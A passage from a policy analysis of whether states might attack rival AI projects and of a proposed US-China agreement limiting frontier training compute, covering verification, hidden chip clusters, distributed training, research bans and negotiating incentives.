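In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They compared these cases statistically with all the pairs of states in which neither had considered an attack. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare.

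The United States and China fit the pattern well, since they fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests diverge on many issues. But the study is about which programmes states target and does not measure how much an attack achieves.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined the known wartime and peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes and asked how far each programme would have got without them. They found some modest delays, but doubted that the conditions that made some attacks succeed would recur against a prepared opponent such as Iran. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes that air strikes may temporarily halt a programme but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

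Even these modest results may overstate how well attacks work. Governments usually attack when they think they have a good chance of success and hold back when the target looks too strong or too well hidden, so the attacks that took place were probably easier than the ones governments considered and rejected.

### Data centres as targets

A data centre that trains frontier models differs from an enrichment plant in ways that partly help and partly hinder an attacker.

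| | Enrichment plant | Frontier data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can be small and underground, but leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can detect | Very large, with heavy power use and waste heat, but its purpose is hard to tell from outside |
| Concentration | Iran had two main plants | A large training run may use one or a few sites, but a leading country has many others |
| Time to rebuild | Months to a few years, if the country makes its own centrifuges | Perhaps a year or two for a new site, much less if spare sites and chips are available |
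| Moving the work | Enriched uranium fits on a few lorries, but centrifuges take time to install | The model and its code travel over a network |

Large data centres are at least as exposed as nuclear plants. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A developer could build deep underground instead, but they estimate that this would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and leave less money for chips. Expanding the site would be extremely difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

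But the model could survive the destruction of the computers if the developer kept a copy at another site. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send the 800-gigabyte model from the earlier example in about 11 minutes. The saved state of an unfinished training run is several times larger, but sending it would still take only about an hour. A developer that saved a copy elsewhere every day would lose at most a day of training.

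The lasting damage would be the loss of chips. Suppose a project has 100 units of computing power and is buying enough chips to double that within a year and again the year after. An attack destroys 40 units, but deliveries continue as planned.

| | Without the attack | With the attack | Delay in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the attack | 100 | 60 | 9 months |
| One year later | 200 | 160 | 4 months |
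| Two years later | 400 | 360 | 2 months |

The last column gives the time the project would normally need to make up the difference. In a fast-growing industry, most of the chips a project will use in two years have not been made yet, so an attack on today's chips loses most of its effect by then. The figures assume that the owner can find buildings and power for the new chips and that nobody cuts off the supply.

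An attack would therefore do more lasting harm to a country that could not easily buy replacements. China is closer to that position than the United States, because export controls keep it from buying the best chips freely. But Chinese developers do much of their work abroad. The United States would have to bomb a friendly country to destroy the chips they rent in Malaysia, and it could get the same result by persuading the chips' owner to stop renting to them.

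In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attacks show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets, even in countries that host them for foreign companies. Vogt and Kollars expect the largest new AI campuses to become targets of high strategic value. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, so the attacks do not show whether bombing could stop one.

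A successful strike could also change the kind of project the attacker faces. The closest AI parallel to Osirak would be an American attack on China at a time when China was not racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that it is racing. If they are right, an attack could turn a set of commercial companies into a secret state programme with far more money. Its engineers would have less contact with outside researchers and its leaders would have a strong reason to hurry, so an attack meant to prevent a misaligned superintelligence might make one more likely. A Chinese attack might increase American companies' effort less, because they already spend so heavily, but it could bring them under military control.

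### When a state would attack an AI project

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war. They consider four factors that leaders would weigh: the power shift they expect, how well an attack or another preventive measure would work, what they would lose by it, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The last factor includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting, which is the commitment problem again.

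All four depend on what leaders believe. A government will feel more pressure to attack if it expects AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for the first country to build it. If it expects AGI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, it can hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

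The nuclear cases make that conclusion plausible. Before attacking, leaders would have to be confident that the power shift was coming, that force would stop it and that the fighting would stay limited. An attack that delayed the rival by only a few months would leave them facing the same threat and an angrier opponent. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller adds that China might not even want to stop an American project. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the technology and try to put it to use faster. Bombing the laboratories would then destroy something China hoped to learn from. In its August report, CNAS similarly advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

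Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, even though the weaker state has more to fear. The state with AGI would know that the technology worked and what it was worth, and might have better weapons and defences. If they are right and the United States gets AGI first, it is the most likely attacker. A Chinese leader who expected an American attack would have another reason to act early.

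Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published estimates of the risk of an attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack, since war between nuclear powers may be very unlikely while sabotage is quite likely. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would require very little investment, and that an attacker with little to lose may try even if success is very unlikely.

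The risk of an attack, though low today, could also rise as officials come to believe in AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for government advisers, because leaders who are convinced that AGI will transform the world may also be more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant seems worse, since they would then learn about AGI in the middle of a crisis. Advisers can reduce the problem by explaining how little a strike might achieve.

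Governments can also make attacks less attractive by spreading AI work over several well-protected data centres. Mueller notes that they must pay for this in advance, and that it may be of little use if they leave one weak point. A government could threaten retaliation instead, but a state losing the AI race might gladly accept an exchange in which both sides lost their AI industries. A government could also try to reassure its rival, for instance by leaving its own data centres vulnerable, but then it could not fully protect them.

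### When both sides have nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states attacked their programmes, and neither did China in 1964. The closest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed rival's programme is from 1969, when Soviet officials considered striking China's nuclear sites during a border conflict. China had only a small arsenal by then, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

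In the same collection, Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would end its independence might accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

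In the earlier example, Beijing valued stopping a dangerous American project at 100 points, and after two signs of danger a missile strike had an expected benefit of about 38. Suppose Beijing counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 points. Even if it ignores every other loss, the strike is worthwhile only if its chance of leading to nuclear war is below about 4%. If Beijing thinks its survival as a state is at stake and values stopping the project at 500 points, it would accept a risk of up to about 19%. A strike that only delayed the project would be worth less in both cases.

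Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already defending itself against a Russian invasion. Mueller thinks an attack on AI facilities would be very unlikely to bring a nuclear response if it stayed below some threshold, though neither side can be sure where that threshold is. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage could fall below it, and they are also easier to deny. Judging by Stuxnet, they may delay a rival programme by between a few weeks and two years.

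A government may misjudge how seriously its rival will take an attack. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers have treated private American companies' achievements as an extension of American state power. Washington might regard an attack on a Chinese company's data centre as a limited measure against a business, while Beijing saw it as an attack on China's future. Rendall and colleagues add that the victim of a secret cyberattack could enter a crisis overconfident, unaware that some of its systems no longer worked. Both sides might then expect to win.

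### Taiwan's chip plants

To delay a rival for longer than bombing data centres could, an attacker would have to stop the supply of new chips. Most of them come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and a war over the island could start for reasons unrelated to chips. Mueller notes that once it began, either side might attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or force it to give in. Vogt and Kollars expect new data centres in the Indo-Pacific to change how armed forces plan for war there.

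If fighting stopped chip production in Taiwan, American developers would lose most of their supply of new chips. They could keep using the chips they had, and TSMC's plants in Arizona could replace a small part of the lost output. Chinese developers would also lose access to new Nvidia chips, whether licensed, rented or smuggled, but Chinese factories could keep making weaker ones. The American lead in computing power would stop growing and might eventually shrink. Stopping production in Taiwan would slow the American project for much longer than an attack on a data centre in Texas, and China could do it as part of a war it had other reasons to fight.

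Export controls may have made an attack on Taiwan's chip plants slightly more tempting to China. Because China can't buy the best chips those plants make, it would lose less if they closed, and it has another reason to build its own factories. The effect is probably small so far, because Chinese companies still depend on Taiwan for many other chips and a war would do enormous damage to China's trade. It would grow if China came to rely on its own chips while the United States still relied on Taiwan's.

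Even a complete halt to chip production in Taiwan would not prevent superintelligence. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a fixed stock of chips can do about 8 times as much after two years. Two governments at war would also have strong reasons to devote those chips to military AI and would have little patience for safety checks.

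## What a mutual limit would contain and how it could be evaded

Export controls, sabotage and airstrikes act on a project from outside, against the wishes of the state that hosts it. An agreement could let inspectors in and hold back both countries' projects instead of one. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose proposal for an international halt came up earlier. It contains fifteen articles with commentary, so readers can check what such a limit would require and where it might fail.

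### The limits on training

The draft sets three thresholds, all measured in FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free, with no report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed after inspectors approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models.

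The ban starts well below the current frontier. The illustrative run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used throughout this report is 36 times the limit, and DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the limit low to allow for error and for better algorithms, and they call all their numbers guesses.

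The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body below it. Other countries would join under rules set by these two. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

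### What 10²⁴ FLOP means in chips

Take the chip from the earlier examples, which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a day it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would use less precise arithmetic, which makes the same chip about two and a half times faster. The table gives both figures, along with the date by which they expect governments to have found and registered clusters of each size. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same speed.

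| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time on the draft's assumptions | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the registration date falls just before the cluster could finish a banned run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, but they are the easiest to see, and inspectors would go to them first.

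### Registering the chips and checking their use

Any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The 16-chip limit is also a guess. An August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), proposed a limit of eight, which is also the number that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly safe.

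Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and would then update the register every 90 days. Countries would also give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so nobody could falsely report working chips as broken. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters, since the appendix allows two years to track down those with fewer than 100 chips.

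Inspectors would then have to establish what the registered chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The draft lists several ways to tell these uses apart, including cameras, power measurements, slower connections between groups of chips (training needs much more communication than running a model) and repeating a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

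Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by the University of Oxford in July 2025, examined whether such checks could work. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- algorithms improve quickly, so that a given number of chips can do much more;
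- armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
- a treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Even so, they found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, although some would need large investments first. They also found that some activities, above all the behaviour of AI in weapons, would stay very hard to verify for political as well as technical reasons. Finally, they found that research and policy work done now would make later agreements easier to verify.

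The core of MIRI's draft is its rules about what happens inside data centres, and verifying compliance with them would require investment. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance in 2025 but could after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

Their preferred method is meant to prove that a computation was legal without revealing it. Suppose China wants to show that a data centre has only been running approved models. Hardware in the data centre turns the data and code into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and China gives this to the United States. China can't later substitute different data, because the fingerprint would no longer match. China then sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. A program there confirms that the fingerprints match, tests whether the work followed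 the rules, and reports only the result, so American officials never see the data.

The fingerprints could come from security features already built into some AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network cables. Harack and colleagues favour developing the network devices as well, because each country could inspect a simple device much more thoroughly than an advanced chip, whose full structure nobody can check without destroying it. They think the devices might take only months to design and install, but many questions about cost and scale remain open.

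The Oxford report makes MIRI's plan more credible, but the two are not independent because Scher is an author of both. The report also implies that an agreement signed this winter would have to start with human inspectors and a lot of idle chips. The fingerprint method covers only data centres that a state has declared. For undeclared ones, Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and spies.

### Hidden clusters

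The simplest way to cheat is to keep some chips off the register. A state would need the chips, a building, electricity, cooling and staff who keep quiet. The chips may be the easiest of these to obtain, since smugglers have already brought large numbers into China and left few accurate sales records. A government that expected an agreement could also set chips aside beforehand.

A thousand chips draw perhaps 1.5 to 2 megawatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, about as much as one or two thousand American homes. A cluster that size could go unnoticed in an industrial district. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much power as a city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Its owner could avoid building new lines by putting it at a site that already has them, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to smelters.

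They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, gives a similar figure for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. But it concludes that inspectors could not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner is actively hiding them. That is far more than a banned run requires, since 10,000 chips could pass the threshold in three days and complete the illustrative frontier run in 104 days.

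A secret project may be easier to detect through its staff than through its buildings. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and forbid governments to punish them. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year (these numbers are also invented). The chance that somebody reports it within a month is only about 15%, so a 1,000-chip cluster would probably finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time undetected. But that run would produce a model much weaker than those already in use. To match the illustrative frontier run, the same cluster would need almost three years, by which time a leak would be nearly certain.

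This is the best argument for setting the threshold so low. A project that broke the limit would still need time to reach a dangerous run, and somebody could notice it in that time. The argument depends, though, on the project staying small and on employees daring to speak. If each employee's chance of reporting it were 0.1% a year, as it might be on a guarded military base, the chance of a leak within three years would fall to 45%.

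A suspicious state could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. The draft has a serious flaw, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The book's companion treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this with a fifteen-member council that can order an inspection by majority vote. A veto would at least look suspicious, but a government might use one to protect military secrets even if it had no hidden chips.

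### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also spread the work over many small clusters, each below the registration limit, and connect them over the internet.

Training one model across several sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then compress their changes, share them and combine them into one model. This needs far less communication, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so some of the computing is wasted.

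Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs split across many sites and found that they could exceed the draft's threshold using only sites too small to require registration. A small company could afford the hardware for a run just over the threshold. Splitting a run across more sites wastes more computing, so a run at the scale of today's frontier models would cost far more and produce a worse model than the same amount of computing in one place. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the threshold. The results for larger runs are extrapolations, some from experiments with much smaller models.

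Watching internet traffic would probably not reveal such a run, since its traffic is encrypted and ordinary in volume. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, using ordinary police and intelligence work, and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. A memory limit helps because each site normally has to hold a copy of the whole model. The MIRI draft includes one, while the companion treaty limits only speed.

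Spreading the work out also has a disadvantage for the cheat. If this wastes half the computing power, a run that 1,000 chips could finish in a month in one building would need 2,000 chips in at least 125 places. The cheat would have to keep twice as many chips out of the records and deal with many more landlords, technicians and electricity bills.

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the strongest sceptical argument and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. I think Mueller overstates the problem for now, because a serious run still needs thousands of specialised chips made in very few factories. His objection would be much stronger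 if ordinary computers were enough.

### Secret chip production

Making new chips in secret, rather than hiding old ones, would be the hardest way for a state to cheat, because it would have to duplicate the supply chain that a few companies now control. Scher guessed in the August talk that about three factories make almost all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Under the draft, monitoring lasts from a chip's fabrication until its installation, and a factory that nobody can monitor must stop making AI chips.

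In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) also says that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. A radically simpler way of making chips would make new ones harder to track, but new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature.

A monitored factory that under-reports its output seems a bigger danger than a secret one. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 chips in 2026. If a plant made that many and concealed 1% of them, 6,000 could go to a hidden cluster. Even if each chip were only two thirds as fast as an H100, the cluster could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a week. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips very accurately, inside Chinese factories that Beijing regards as vital to its independence from American technology.

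### Research that makes a small run as good as a large one

All the rules described so far limit the amount of computing, but better algorithms get more out of the same amount. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, close to the estimate discussed earlier. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. Rahman, modelling a treaty that slows research without stopping it, assumes the requirement falls by a factor of 1.5 each year.

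| Yearly improvement | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | When it matches today's run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ | When one chip can do the work of today's 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 years | 7 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 years | 2½ years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | Under 11 months | 8 months |

The technical body could lower the threshold to keep up. But if the computing needed fell threefold each year, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, and the draft lets anyone do runs of that size without reporting them. The limit on unregistered clusters would also shrink, until it reached ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps that give little warning. The transformer alone cut the computing needed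 to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

For these reasons the draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, training it across scattered sites, and improving AI chips and how they are made. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

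A research ban that only halved the pace of algorithmic progress would not be enough for a halt that might have to last decades. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to stay behind the illustrative frontier run for twenty years, governments would have to hold that progress below about 20% a year.

A few able people with some chips and time could break the research ban. Detection would rely mainly on tracking such people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview them, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. If several well-known scientists left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival's intelligence service might notice. Monitors might also find a new method in the code of a training run. But a small group trying an unusual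 approach on ordinary computers could easily escape attention, and Scher described verification of the research ban as one of the plan's big uncertainties.

Tracking researchers also works only while humans do the research. The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, none seemed able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That assumption is now much weaker, given OpenAI's figures for its own research agents. A government that signed the agreement now would have to check what people were asking permitted models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run.

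Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. The illustrative model, an 800-gigabyte file, would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so an unregistered cluster could run it legally. A state also could not prove that it had deleted such a model, since a copy might exist anywhere. Once models that can do AI research are widely available, much of that research could continue despite a ban on research by humans.

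### The surveillance a research ban would need

One objection to a ban on certain research is that it cannot be enforced without monitoring the people who might do that research. Scientists who had done nothing wrong would face employment checks, resident auditors and interviews, some of them conducted by foreign officials. The technical body could also add forbidden topics as the field changed, so researchers could not be sure that a legal project would stay legal.

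Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the system for restricting it. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments have already imposed similar restrictions. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, American information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Until 1996, the United States treated some encryption methods as munitions.

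These precedents are weaker than they look. Scher acknowledges that it is still unclear whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional. In the best-known case, the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the suit before a higher court could rule. The controls on encryption mostly failed to stop its spread. Also, few people have an innocent reason to design a warhead, but thousands of companies routinely work on making software learn more efficiently.

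The comparison with a superintelligence controlled by ten people is fair if that is where the world is heading, but a milder agreement that limited training and chips and left research alone might still be better. It would last only a few years at the present rate of progress, but it would need much less surveillance, and those years might be enough to improve verification or alignment. Surveillance of researchers would also affect the two countries differently. An American researcher could challenge an auditor in court, while a Chinese one would have little protection, and a limit on research would give Beijing an internationally approved reason to watch its scientists.

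### How long the scheme might work

Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". Their July 2026 conference version kept that wording, along with the warning that advances in AI could make the scheme less effective. They say the agreement could fail because of secret state projects or countries that don't join, and they find it hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. They also worry that a state that broke away could move quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would end most of the useful work that AI does now.

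Barnett sorts the threats by whether governments could undo them. Engineers could repair monitoring devices that a state had found a way to fool, but chips scattered around the world would be difficult to collect, and published algorithms and released models would be almost impossible to take back. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first that can improve itself without help, so governments might learn only afterwards that they had waited too long. Barnett advises starting with steps that don't commit anyone to a halt, such as requiring new chips to report their location and keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries.

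I find the scheme convincing for large data centres, given a few years of preparation. It could probably stop companies from openly training bigger models, which is how most progress has happened. It would be much less reliable against a determined government with a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips and a small team of scientists, especially if AI systems did most of the team's work.

### Protective actions

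As a last resort, the draft lets a member state take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The state may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It may act against members and non-members, including countries that have left. Except in an emergency, it should try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, avoid harming civilians where practical, and not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

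This builds a version of MAIM into a treaty and repairs some of MAIM's weaknesses. Both sides would know where the red line was. Inspectors would supply better evidence than spies alone, so cheating would be more likely to fail. Holding back would be worth more, because a state that did so would know that its rival was under the same limit.

The red line is very broad, however. The draft treats any unauthorised run over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a careless company was training a translation program. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would make that judgment first, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. If the council's usual consensus rule applied, an attacker with a seat on the council could block any finding against itself.

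A joint American and Chinese threat would be formidable to a small country outside the agreement. But between the two powers, the promise not to retaliate is the weakest provision, because a government whose data centre had just been bombed, perhaps by mistake, would decide for itself whether to keep that promise. If the United States or China violated the agreement, the other would more likely penalise it by resuming its own project.

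## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a mutual limit

Inspectors can only enforce a limit that both governments have agreed to. China has a particular reason to refuse one, because it is behind and stopping both countries' projects where they are would keep it behind.

### The second-place problem

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States worries that its developers would stop while Chinese developers caught up, openly or in secret.

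An example with invented numbers shows how a freeze can fail even if it would make both countries much safer. Suppose each country values finishing first at 100 points, finishing second at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 36%, as in the earlier two-project example. If there is no catastrophe, China has a 30% chance of finishing first. Racing is then worth

0.64 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) ≈ 28 points

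to China. A freeze cuts the risk to 10% but makes it certain that China finishes second, so it is worth only 0.9 × 20 = 18 points.

| | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 28 | 49 |
| Freeze, with China certain to stay second | 18 | 90 |
| Limit that leaves each country's chance of finishing first unchanged | 40 | 68 |

China refuses the freeze, but both countries would prefer the limit in the last row to racing. On these numbers, both would gain from any limit that left China with between a 14% and a 57% chance of finishing first. A temporary pause might achieve that, or a limit that took effect only after China had partly caught up.

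Whether each government would accept a limit also depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If Beijing put the risk of catastrophe at 60% instead of 36%, racing would be worth slightly less than 18 points to it, so it would accept even the freeze. If Washington thought a limit would not make anyone safer, it would reject any limit that reduced its chance of finishing first.

### Whether a pause would give away the American lead

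The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, states the American worry bluntly. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that this worry misjudges what Beijing can do. Vagle's title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although the United States was ahead.

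*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could pace its AI development and still stay ahead. Pacing here means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use. Parrack's reason is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage worth years, whereas its lead in research is only a few months. The argument depends on the compute advantage lasting, and smuggling and overseas rental both reduce it.

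*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, and it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind and at first owes 81% of its progress to the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan took both the gap and the catch-up time from a published scenario, so the example shows how catching up could take longer than the original lead, but does not measure China's position. It fits the earlier evidence that copying accounts for much of the speed at which Chinese developers follow American ones.

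A project a year ahead of its rivals could risk a short pause on its own to see whether others joined. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and Irving concedes that companies rarely act on such evidence. Washington would have the same difficulty judging whether a pause was influencing Beijing.

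### Threatening to throttle

Goldstein and Salib respond to the second-place problem by arguing that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual slowdown. China would then compare the deal with a race in which it was much worse off. In the example above, China would accept the freeze if the threat cut its chance of winning the race from 30% to about 10%. A better offer would make a smaller threat sufficient. If the deal made second place worth 25 points instead of 20, the threat would have to cut China's chance only to about 19%.

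Washington could restrict China's supply of chips and computing power, or its overall trade with the United States. Restricting chips is the stronger threat. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Over a longer period, the same threat encourages China to make itself immune to it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, on the return of H20 sales in 2025, concludes that the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. China's low orders for the H200 suggest that the drive continues even when Washington is willing to sell. But the United States never offered to lift those controls in return for a slowdown, which weakens this as evidence against Goldstein and Salib. A country will build its own factories if it expects to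 be cut off whatever it does, but it might build them more slowly or not at all if it could end the pressure by accepting a limit.

For that to work, Beijing would have to believe that the pressure would end. American chip policy has changed direction several times in four years, and officials defend the controls as a way to stay ahead, which is a reason to keep them after any deal. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. If Beijing believes him, it will expect the controls to stay.

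A threat to trade in general would be less credible, because China can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* calls the result mutual leverage. Washington may already have yielded to China's leverage once. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says Washington allowed H200 sales to China because it feared disruption to trade. Chinese officials who share this view would expect Washington to back down again.

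Threatening China's chip supply might help bring about an agreement if the threat came soon, with a believable offer to withdraw it and an American commitment to slow down too. Otherwise, China is more likely to respond by building more chip factories. It might also sign an agreement and keep building the factories as insurance.

### Why chips are a poor reward

If the threat is throttling, the natural reward for slowing down is access to chips. Gan's model shows why offering that reward could undermine the agreement it was meant to secure.

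In Gan's example of a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work would catch up. A follower needs 12 months to reach the frozen leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, so the leader has less than half as long to find out and respond. Each country therefore has to watch the other more closely, until monitoring costs one of them more than the agreement is worth to it. Gan calculates that this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months.

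In these figures, halving the response time doubles the monitoring required. If monitoring were twice as expensive, the shortest workable response time would therefore be about 13.8 months. Only 12 months are available even on the first day, so the countries could not sustain the agreement at all. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months. At the original cost, it could last 25.5 months if both countries also did matching safety research that the other could verify.

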